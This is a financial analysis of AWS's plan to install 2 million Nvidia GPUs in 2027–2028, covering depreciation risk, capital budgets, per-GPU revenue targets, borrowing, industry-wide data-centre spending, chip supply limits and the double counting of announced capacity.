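New chips can make older ones less valuable long before the older ones break. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early Vera Rubin systems delivered 5 times as much inference per dollar as the original Blackwell racks on one model, DeepSeek R1. If the generation after Rubin brought a similar improvement and customers could get as many of the new chips as they wanted, AWS might have to cut its prices for Rubin by up to 80 percent to compete.

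If the chips had a useful life of only three years, yearly depreciation would rise from about $50 billion to $88 billion. Epoch AI's model gives a proportionally smaller increase, from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion per gigawatt, because it also includes costs that don't depend on how long the chips last.

Amazon could also keep its six-year depreciation schedule and take the loss later. After three years, the $255 billion of equipment would be on its books at about $128 billion. If the equipment were then worth a quarter of what Amazon paid, Amazon would have to write off about $64 billion.

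AWS wouldn't necessarily stop using the GPUs. Each one uses about $1,800 of electricity a year, while equipment depreciation is roughly $23,000. Once AWS has bought a GPU, running it makes sense as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, even if AWS never recovers the full purchase price.

A shortage of power could change that. In the same tests, Vera Rubin delivered 5.4 times as much inference per megawatt as the original Blackwell racks. If AWS had plenty of money but no spare power, it could do far more work by replacing its old GPUs, even if they were still profitable.

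AWS could reuse most of the $85 billion of buildings and power equipment when it replaces the chips, although denser racks might need new cooling. Nvidia expects the Ohio campus to go through several generations of equipment over 20 years. If each set of chips lasts six years, the AWS buildings could similarly house five sets over 30 years.

Assuming a three-year life is a reasonable stress test, but five to six years is more likely for GPUs that arrive in 2027. AWS's long customer contracts should protect much of its revenue from falling prices. The last GPUs delivered are at more risk, because Rubin Ultra's successor, Feynman, is due in 2028.

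## How Amazon can pay for it

Amazon can probably pay for the 2 million GPUs, but only if it keeps borrowing. The estimated cost of $340 billion is about one and a half times Amazon's capital budget for 2026, and Amazon already spends more on buildings and equipment than its operations bring in. For the plan to pay off, each GPU would have to earn about $41,000 a year.

### The plan against Amazon's budget

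Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025 and should reach about $220 billion in 2026, including the $20 billion that higher memory prices added. Most of the money is for AWS, but the total also covers robots, chips and satellites.

Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 but hasn't said how much. Its capex was $53.1 billion in the second quarter, according to StatementDog's call transcript, and $75.9 billion in the third, according to 鲍. Four quarters at the third-quarter pace would total about $304 billion, so $300 billion is a reasonable assumption for 2027.

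The next table spreads the cost of the GPU plan evenly over two years and compares it with both budgets.

| Cost estimate | Cost per year | Share of 2026 budget | Share of a $300 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, $250 billion | $125 billion | 57% | 42% |
| Working value, $340 billion | $170 billion | 77% | 57% |
| High, $460 billion | $230 billion | 105% | 77% |

At the working value, a $300 billion budget would leave $130 billion for everything else, about as much as Amazon's total capex in 2025. That money would have to pay for Trainium systems, the rest of the March GPUs, ordinary cloud servers, warehouses and satellites. At the high estimate, only $70 billion would be left, and Amazon would probably have to raise its budget again or delay something.

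### How much each GPU has to earn

The plan's capital and electricity cost about $76 billion a year, including Epoch AI's allowance for investors' returns. Staff, maintenance and other running costs would add $1,600 to $4,000 per GPU a year, based on Wing VC's figures for a Blackwell rack. At $3,000 per GPU, they would add $6 billion, and the GPUs would need to bring in about $82 billion a year, or $41,000 each, to cover the total.

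AWS rents out GPUs by the hour, so it helps to convert that figure:

**hourly price = yearly revenue needed per GPU ÷ (8,760 × share of hours sold)**

If AWS sells 85 percent of the hours, it needs about $5.50 per GPU-hour. Other financial targets give different prices:

| Target | Revenue per year | Per GPU | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover all costs over six years, with no profit | $55 billion | $27,000 | $3.70 |
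| Earn the return Epoch AI assumes | $82 billion | $41,000 | $5.50 |
| Match AWS's current operating margin of 39% | $90 billion | $45,000 | $6.00 |
| Recover the cost of the equipment in three years | $95 billion | $47,000 | $6.40 |

Amazon's expectations are closest to the last row. In July, Jassy said AWS's servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to break even. That average covers ordinary servers as well as AI systems, so Nvidia GPUs could take longer.

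At $5.50 per GPU-hour, AWS would need to charge $44 an hour for an eight-GPU server and about $400 for a 72-GPU rack. AWS's posted rental prices should be well above those figures, because most of its new AI capacity goes to customers with contracts of at least five years, and large customers usually negotiate discounts.

The plan requires each new Nvidia GPU to earn far more than AWS's average AI chip does now. In July, Jassy put AI revenue at well over $25 billion a year, and Amazon had received 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March. Even if AI revenue were $40 billion and AWS had no older AI chips, that would be only about $19,000 per chip. This is a low benchmark for Nvidia GPUs, because more than half of those chips were Trainium, which Amazon designs to be cheaper, and some may do work for Amazon itself.

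### When the cash goes out and comes back

In his letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. A simplified version of the GPU plan shows how this affects cash:

- AWS installs a million GPUs at an even pace in 2027 and another million in 2028.
- It pays for each year's buildings the year before, and for computing equipment three months before use.
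- Each GPU brings in $41,000 a year from the day it starts, and costs $4,800 a year to run.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $74 billion | $170 billion | $96 billion | 0 |
| Revenue | 0 | $20 billion | $61 billion | $82 billion |
| Running costs | 0 | $2 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| **Cash for the year** | **−$74 billion** | **−$152 billion** | **−$42 billion** | **+$72 billion** |

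By the end of 2028, the plan would have used $268 billion more cash than it brought in. AWS would recover that money during 2032, when the oldest GPUs would be about five years old. Taxes and interest would make the recovery later, and a higher rental price would make it sooner.

The hardest year is 2027, when AWS would be paying for buildings for 2028 while buying most of the first million GPUs. Actual spending in 2026 may be lower than $74 billion, because AWS usually starts spending on a data center two years ahead and may have paid for some of the buildings in 2025.

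Jassy argues that AWS went through the same cycle in its early years, spending heavily first and earning the money back later. Cash flow should recover once revenue grows faster than capex. But if AWS starts an even larger plan in 2029, the recovery will take longer to appear in Amazon's accounts.

### Amazon's cash flow in September 2026

Amazon's operations bring in more cash every year, but its spending is growing much faster. Amazon's third-quarter results give these totals for the 12 months to 30 September:

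| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $130.7 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Net spending on property and equipment | $115.9 billion | $210.7 billion |
| **Free cash flow** | **$14.8 billion** | **−$42.4 billion** |

Amazon spent about $1.25 on property and equipment for every dollar its operations brought in. Free cash flow for the 12 months to June was minus $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), so it fell by about $35 billion in a single quarter.

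AWS is very profitable. Its revenue rose 39 percent in the third quarter to $46.0 billion, and it earned $17.8 billion in operating income, nearly two-thirds of Amazon's total. That income is after depreciation on the equipment in use, but before the cost of equipment that AWS has bought and not yet installed.

If operating cash flow grows by another 29 percent, as it did in the past year, it will reach about $217 billion. With capex of $300 billion, Amazon would be about $83 billion short in 2027. It would have to borrow that amount, use its savings or sell assets.

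### Borrowing and leases

Amazon has already borrowed more than that in 2026. In its first-quarter filing, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of new long-term debt, compared with $0.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Several bond sales followed:

- **June:** C$14 billion (about US$10 billion), the largest bond sale ever in Canadian dollars, according to *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026).
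- **July:** at least $25 billion, in eight parts, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).
- **September:** £4.25 billion (about $5.8 billion), Amazon's first bonds in sterling, according to *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026).
- **December:** $13 billion of convertible bonds, which could rise to $15 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*.

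These total at least $107 billion. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, that much debt would cost about $5.4 billion a year in interest, less than a third of AWS's operating income for a single quarter. Interest is therefore not an immediate problem, but several more years of similar borrowing would make it a significant cost.

The convertible bonds pay only 0.75 percent interest because their owners can exchange them for Amazon shares at about $341 each, 30 percent above the closing price on 1 December. If the shares rise past that level, existing shareholders could own a smaller part of the company. Amazon is spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts to limit this effect.

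Amazon hasn't tied the money from its proposed debt offering to the GPU plan. Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026) lists capex as one possible use, along with acquisitions and repaying debt. In July, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said the company had many options for funding AWS's growth but did not say which it would choose.

Leasing is one option. By the end of 2025, Amazon had signed $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*. Only $9.1 billion of that was due in 2027 and $6.4 billion in 2028, while $61.7 billion was due after 2030. These figures cover all of Amazon, with no separate amount for data centers.

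Amazon is also leasing more. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 list $19.9 billion of assets acquired under operating leases, up from $15.4 billion the year before. But leasing buildings would only slightly reduce the capital needed for the GPU plan, because buildings are only a quarter of the cost. If AWS leased a quarter of them, it would need about $21 billion less than the full $340 billion.

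The purchase commitments in the same filing are far too small to cover the GPUs, so most of the plan's cost was still to come at the end of 2025.

### Amazon's case for spending

Amazon's main argument is that it has already sold most of AWS's capacity for 2027 and a good part of 2028. The backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, more than three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. Jassy also wrote in the spring that customers had committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity Amazon was paying for in 2026.

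Amazon expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon (2026) reported AWS revenue of $37.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Adding about $88 billion for the next two quarters and about $50 billion for the fourth would bring the year's total to about $176 billion. Two years of 40 percent growth would raise annual revenue to about $345 billion in 2028, $169 billion more than in 2026.

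The GPUs would need to bring in $61 billion of that increase in 2028, or 36 percent. They also account for about 35 percent of the new power AWS is likely to need by the end of that year. The forecast growth is therefore enough to pay for the GPUs without assuming they earn an unusually large share of the new revenue. But the forecast is Amazon's own, and AWS has only just reached 39 percent growth.

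AWS can also cut back if demand weakens. It buys servers only a few months before using them, and Jassy told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." AWS has to commit early to the $85 billion of buildings and power equipment, but it can decide later on the $255 billion of computing equipment, unless it has to place firm orders sooner to secure scarce GPUs.

### The sceptics' objections

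**A few AI labs account for much of the backlog.** Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion. If the backlog includes nearly all of both commitments, they make up more than a third of it.

Amazon replies that the backlog is diverse and that contracts protect it. Anthropic has to pay its minimum even if it uses less. But this protection depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, and Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to all its computing suppliers, about 13 times its annual revenue as reported in the spring. AI labs' revenue has been growing very quickly, though.

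The minimum is also small compared with the capacity involved. It averages $11 billion a year, which would cover only about 1 GW of Nvidia GPUs. Trainium is cheaper, but that amount probably wouldn't cover the full 5 GW that Anthropic may use.

The bigger difficulty for the GPU plan is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's gigawatt commitments are for Trainium, so a large part of the backlog is not evidence of demand for the 2 million GPUs. Amazon hasn't published how much of the rest of the backlog is for Nvidia systems, as opposed to storage, databases and other services. Because the labs' commitments are for Trainium, AWS would lose Trainium revenue first if one of them ran into trouble, and could give the freed power to Nvidia GPUs.

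**Amazon is helping to fund Anthropic, an AWS customer.** It has invested about $18 billion in the company and committed up to $15 billion more, so some of the money Anthropic pays AWS may have come from Amazon. But even if Anthropic spent the whole $33 billion on AWS, most of its spending commitment, at least $77 billion, would have to come from other investors or its own customers.

Amazon's accounts are harder to read because Anthropic is both a customer and an investment. Anthropic's payments to AWS count toward free cash flow, but Amazon's investments in Anthropic are not subtracted from it. Net income includes large gains that bring in no cash. In the second quarter, Amazon reported $62.6 billion of net income, including $53.4 billion of non-operating income that came mainly from its stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic struggled, Amazon could lose a major customer and much of the value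 of its investment at the same time.

**The chips may lose their value before they have paid for themselves.** Amazon says its servers break even in under three years, last at least five to six, and mostly go to customers who sign for at least five years. On these figures, a fall in rental prices in the fourth year would reduce Amazon's profit but wouldn't leave it with a loss on the equipment. Jassy also said in October that older Trainium chips were renting short-term for more than in the first half of the year.

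That is good evidence that older chips keep their value while computing power is scarce, but much weaker evidence about 2030, when many more chips will be running. The long contracts fix AWS's prices, which protects its revenue if rental prices fall but reduces its profit if costs rise. If AWS agreed prices for 2027 before memory became so expensive, it may earn less on those GPUs than it planned. Jassy says AWS takes current costs into account in new contracts.

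The objections apply more strongly to the later part of the plan. Reserved capacity should support the GPUs that arrive in 2027, but those arriving in late 2028 depend more on companies that have barely started to use AI at scale. Jassy expects those companies to become the largest source of demand, but he said he doesn't know whether their use will grow as steeply as the AI labs' has.

### How investors reacted

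Investors welcomed Amazon's higher spending in July but had become worried about it by October. When Amazon raised its 2026 budget to $220 billion on 30 July, its shares rose more than 9 percent in after-hours trading. On 29 October, it kept the same budget and reported even faster AWS growth, but its shares fell 7 percent after hours.

Cash flow was only part of the reason. Amazon's total revenue slightly missed expectations, and it forecast lower fourth-quarter operating income than analysts had predicted. Advertising revenue grew by 12 percent, down from 26 percent in the previous quarter, although Amazon attributed much of the slowdown to the earlier date of its Prime Day sale. Profits from these businesses help pay for AWS's expansion, including the GPUs.

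Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, plummeted the same day after it also reported spending more cash than it brought in, according to D'Innocenzio. D'Innocenzio also described worries about data center spending across the AI industry, and Herrera wrote that any sign of a slowdown scared investors who feared a bubble.

A lower share price doesn't reduce Amazon's cash, and the company can still borrow. On 1 December, about a month after its shares fell, it priced the $13 billion convertible bond at a very low interest rate. The greater risk is that lenders start to share shareholders' doubts in 2027, when Amazon will probably need the most cash.

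## How the plan compares with the rest of the 2026 buildout

The AWS plan would account for about one-seventh of the money that analysts expect cloud companies to spend in 2027, and about one-eighth of Nvidia's data center sales in its next fiscal year. Its share of the industry's new power is less certain, between 13 and 23 percent. The plan is very large but within what the industry can already do. Oracle recently installed more GPUs in one quarter than AWS would need to install in an average quarter.

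### What the other companies are spending

Companies define capital spending differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. Some companies include finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases.

| Company | 2026 capex | Latest quarter × 4 | 2027 guidance | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $304 billion | Significantly more than 2026 | Cash spending, including warehouses, robots and satellites |
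| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $205 billion | None reported in dollars | Cash purchases of property and equipment |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $181 billion | None reported in dollars | Purchases plus finance leases |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | None reported in dollars | Purchases plus principal payments on finance leases |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion, June 2026 to May 2027 | $114 billion | Same figure, up to May | Spending before subtracting customers' prepayments |

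The Alphabet range is the sum of two figures from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*: the $132 billion the company spent in the first three quarters and the $63 billion to $73 billion more it needs to spend to meet its plan. Like Amazon, Alphabet is raising money from investors. It sold $12.4 billion of new shares and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter.

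Microsoft spent less than analysts had forecast because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026. The share of its capex that goes on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, has risen from half to about three-quarters in a year, according to Microsoft's October results.

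Meta's range comes from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), and the note on its leases comes from *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Oracle is the smallest spender in the table, but its spending is growing fastest. Its quarterly capex rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion in a year, and its debt has reached $125 billion, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Oracle told investors on its September earnings call that it would spend at most $70 billion of its own cash in the fiscal year, because some customers pay in advance.

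### The $1.2 trillion forecast for 2027

Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies worldwide to spend $1.2 trillion on capex in 2027, according to a 24 September 2026 report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. According to Yicai's headline, memory and storage make up more than half of that. That share is hard to reconcile with a Vera Rubin rack, where memory is 26 percent of the cost, so the total is safer to use than the breakdown.

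Gerut reports the same total from Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts. Their consensus is that spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. This forecast may not be independent of Morgan Stanley's, because a consensus can include forecasts from Morgan Stanley's analysts.

The forecast is demanding but plausible. At their latest quarterly pace, the five companies in the table would spend about $944 billion a year, so reaching $1.2 trillion would require 27 percent more spending. Some of that spending could also come from smaller cloud companies.

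At the working estimate of $170 billion a year, the AWS plan's cost equals 14 percent of the 2027 forecast. The share is 10 percent at the low cost estimate and 19 percent at the high one.

### Large commitments in gigawatts

Announcements in dollars are hard to compare because they cover different assets and periods. Gigawatts are a better basis for comparison, as long as finished data centers are counted separately from distant plans.

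| Status | Commitment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Running | All capacity AWS added in 2025 | 3.9 GW |
| Running | Oracle's deliveries to customers, June to August 2026 | 0.85 GW |
| Under construction | Last two buildings of Oracle's Abilene campus | About 0.2 GW |
| Under construction | Oracle's Shackleford campus | About 1 GW |
| Contracted | Trainium capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to 7 GW |
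| Contracted | First phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus | 4.25 GW |
| Announced | AWS's 2 million GPUs | About 7 GW, estimated |
| Announced | Later phases of OpenAI's Ohio campus | Up to 3.75 GW |
| Announced, then replaced | OpenAI's letter of intent with Nvidia | At least 10 GW |

The AWS plan is in the "announced" group because AWS has not linked the GPUs to particular contracts or sites. Some of the buildings are almost certainly under construction, since GPUs due in 2027 need buildings that AWS started in 2025 or 2026. Microsoft is missing because it reported buildings instead of gigawatts. It said on its October earnings call that it added 24 data centers in the third quarter.

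Even capacity that is already running is hard to measure consistently. Oracle has delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's estimates there ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Oracle may be counting only IT power. Adding cooling and losses at Epoch AI's typical peak PUE of 1.4 would bring each building to 144 MW, just inside Epoch AI's range.

Oracle's record quarter is the best available comparison for the AWS plan. Oracle delivered 850 MW that quarter, which co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said included more than 300,000 GPUs. AWS needs to install an average of 250,000 a quarter to reach 2 million in eight quarters. Oracle has reached that pace only once. The 850 MW was nearly three times the previous quarter's deliveries and 73 percent of the previous fiscal year's total, which was therefore about 1.2 GW.

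Oracle's figures can also be used to check the power estimate. They imply at most 2.8 kW per GPU, while the earlier calculation gave about 2.5 kW of site power for Blackwell Ultra and 3.7 kW for Rubin. Most of Oracle's GPUs were probably from the Blackwell generation, because Rubin had barely started shipping. Nvidia's figures for the Ohio campus imply 2.8 kW per GPU.

### The plan's share of Nvidia's output

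Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it makes. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that the company gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Vera Rubin. The share therefore has to be estimated from revenue.

Nvidia's fiscal 2028 nearly matches calendar 2027. Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75 percent that year, up from an earlier forecast of 70 percent, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. The calculation has five steps:

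1. **Fiscal 2027 revenue:** Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for the second quarter and $115.8 billion for the third, and it forecasts $130 billion for the fourth. Assuming about $80 billion for the first, the total is $422 billion.
2. **Fiscal 2028 revenue:** $422 billion × 1.75 = $739 billion
3. **Data center part:** data centers brought in $107.6 billion of the third quarter's revenue, or 93 percent. The same share of $739 billion is $687 billion.
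4. **AWS's part:** Nvidia should deliver about a million of the GPUs that year, half of the plan. Half of the estimated $180 billion in Nvidia revenue is $90 billion.
5. **Share:** $90 billion ÷ $687 billion = **13 percent**

The amount Nvidia earns per GPU is the most important uncertainty. If Nvidia receives $120 billion from the whole plan, the share falls to 9 percent. Nvidia's figures for the Ohio campus imply $225 billion, which would raise the share to 16 percent. The assumed first-quarter revenue matters much less, because an error of $10 billion would change the total by about 2 percent.

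AWS's total purchases will be larger because the March plan overlaps with this one. If AWS receives 1.5 million GPUs from both plans in 2027 at the same average price, its share rises to about 20 percent.

An estimate for 2028 is much rougher because Nvidia has given no forecast for fiscal 2029. Under the delivery schedule Kress described, 500,000 of the GPUs would remain, worth about $45 billion. If deliveries follow Amazon's calendar, the figure could be $90 billion.

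| Nvidia's data center revenue in fiscal 2029 | 500,000 GPUs left | 1 million GPUs left |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, $687 billion | 7% | 13% |
| Up 30%, $893 billion | 5% | 10% |

The plan will probably become a smaller part of Nvidia's business over time, unless AWS increases it again.

Nvidia's commitments suggest that it has prepared for this growth. Shilov puts one portion of the $540 billion total, probably the amount promised to suppliers, at $390 billion. At the gross margin Nvidia expects, products that sell for $739 billion would cost about $203 billion to make, so $390 billion of supply commitments would cover almost two years of production at the fiscal 2028 rate. The commitments don't guarantee two years of GPUs, because some of the money may be for later years or for things other than parts.

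### How much of the industry's new power?

Nvidia's sales forecast of $687 billion implies about 17 GW of new data center power at Kress's figure of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt. This analysis assumes that Nvidia earns less per GPU and that each GPU needs more power, which gives about 27 GW.

The IEA forecasts much slower growth, an average increase of 93 TWh a year from 2025 to 2030. At a load factor of 0.70, that equals about 15 GW of new site power each year for all data centers, including those with no Nvidia GPUs.

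The AWS plan adds about 3.5 GW a year. That is 23 percent of the growth the IEA forecasts and 13 percent of the 27 GW a year that Nvidia's customers would need.

Both forecasts could be right for a time. New GPUs can replace older ones at sites that already have power, and the IEA's figure is an average, so individual years can differ from it. But if Nvidia grows as fast as it expects and power companies don't build much faster than the IEA expects, some customers will probably receive GPUs before they have the electricity to run them. In that case, finished buildings would be worth more to AWS than an early place in Nvidia's queue.

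### What limits the supply of GPUs

Nvidia designs its GPUs but depends on other companies to make them. Three parts of production are especially hard to expand.

**Leading-edge wafers.** TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's dies on silicon wafers 30 centimeters across. Each die is close to the largest size the printing machines can handle, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. Two million packages with two dies each would need 4 million dies, or about 67,000 wafers, before allowing for faulty dies. Nvidia competes for these wafers with phone makers and other AI chip designers.

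A factory then joins the dies and memory on a base layer with extremely fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The assembly is several times larger than a single die, so fewer fit on each wafer of base layers. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because one bad connection can ruin several good parts.

Blackwell Ultra and Rubin packages each have eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, with 12 memory chips per stack. Two million GPUs would need 16 million stacks, or about 190 million chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of this memory. When they use more factory space for it, they have less for ordinary memory, which pushes up the price of both.

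Memory is probably the tightest of the three, judging by how sharply its price has risen. That could change quickly, because extra memory is useless without enough packaging, and vice versa. New chip factories take years to build, so companies have already made most of the investments that determine output in 2027.

Amazon can't fully avoid these limits by using Trainium, because Trainium chips, like Google's AI chips, also need advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Moving an order from Nvidia to Trainium changes who gets these scarce parts but doesn't increase the supply.

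Demand for older GPUs shows how scarce computing power has become. Magouyrk said Oracle renewed or resold every GPU whose contract expired in the quarter at a 20 percent higher price, although most were at least four years old. Oracle's customers were using 97.9 percent of its GPUs. Oracle benefits from presenting demand as strong, but customers would hardly pay more for old chips if new ones were easy to get.

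### Does a large order secure a place in the queue?

A large order helps AWS secure GPUs, but it doesn't put AWS ahead of Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia reserves production at its suppliers, then decides how to divide the finished GPUs among its customers. AWS's priority therefore depends on its agreement with Nvidia, and neither company has published the terms. A firm order with money paid in advance would give AWS a much stronger claim than a public plan.

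The size of AWS's plan didn't give the company exclusive early access to Vera Rubin. Blackwood lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as the companies running partner racks by mid-November. AWS isn't on the list, though it had announced its 2 million GPUs in August. It may have had racks that Nvidia didn't mention, and it opened its Rubin service to customers just two weeks later.

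Amazon prefers to buy servers late, but Nvidia has to order memory and packaging much earlier. If GPUs stay scarce, AWS may have to make firm commitments sooner to secure supply, which would make the late-2028 GPUs harder to cancel.

Having buildings ready could matter just as much. A customer that can't install its GPUs has less reason to take delivery, and Nvidia has plenty of other buyers. Even the richest companies can run into this problem, as Microsoft did when its third-party capacity was late.

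### Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang's resignation in mid-November has had no visible effect on the plan. On 17 November, Kress, the interim chief executive, raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 and told investors that it was "business as usual at Nvidia," Wheatley reports. AWS and Nvidia both repeated the 2 million figure on 1 December.

It is unclear how long the change will last. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said on the November call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back as chief executive. But an EconoTimes headline about remarks Kress made on 1 December refers to "Huang's Return" and calls her Nvidia's CFO. If Huang has taken back his old job, the interruption lasted less than three weeks.

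A longer absence could matter more for GPUs due in 2028, because Huang has led Nvidia's dealings with its largest customers and suppliers for decades. For GPUs due in 2027, Nvidia's existing supply commitments and the readiness of AWS's buildings matter much more than his absence.

### Counting the same capacity twice

Adding up the figures that companies announce makes the buildout look much larger than it is, because several companies can announce the same data center. An AI lab announces a contract for computing power, a cloud company announces spending on the data center, and Nvidia announces the sale of the GPUs. A developer that owns the building may announce it too.

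The AWS plan shows how large the error can become:

| Who reports it | What they count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue from its products | $180 billion |
| Amazon | Spending on equipment and buildings | $340 billion |
| AWS's customers | Five years of rent at the price AWS needs | $410 billion |
| **Incorrect total** | | **$930 billion** |

The assets cost $340 billion, and that already includes Nvidia's $180 billion. Customers' rent is what pays for the assets over time.

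Capacity figures overlap in the same way. The 4.25 GW first phase of the Ohio campus can appear as a SoftBank project, an OpenAI lease or a site that Nvidia is backing. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model in Abilene, in data centers that Oracle supplies, so both companies can reasonably count the 618 MW there in their computing capacity.

Anthropic's contracts could also lead to double counting. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033. Microsoft will use part of its $170 billion a year in capex to provide that computing, so the commitment is not additional investment. If Microsoft rents some of the capacity from another company, that company's spending may overlap as well. Finance leases make this overlap harder to spot, because Microsoft can count a leased building as capex after the owner has already counted the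 construction cost.

Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five times its planned capex for 2026. Some of it will probably become capex in later years, so adding the total to Alphabet's future budgets would count that part twice.

The safest way to measure spending is to count each asset once, at the company that pays for it. The safest way to measure power in a given year is to count each site once and include only the capacity that should be running by then. If an AI lab announces a large contract for Nvidia GPUs at AWS in 2027, those GPUs will probably be part of the 2 million unless AWS says otherwise.
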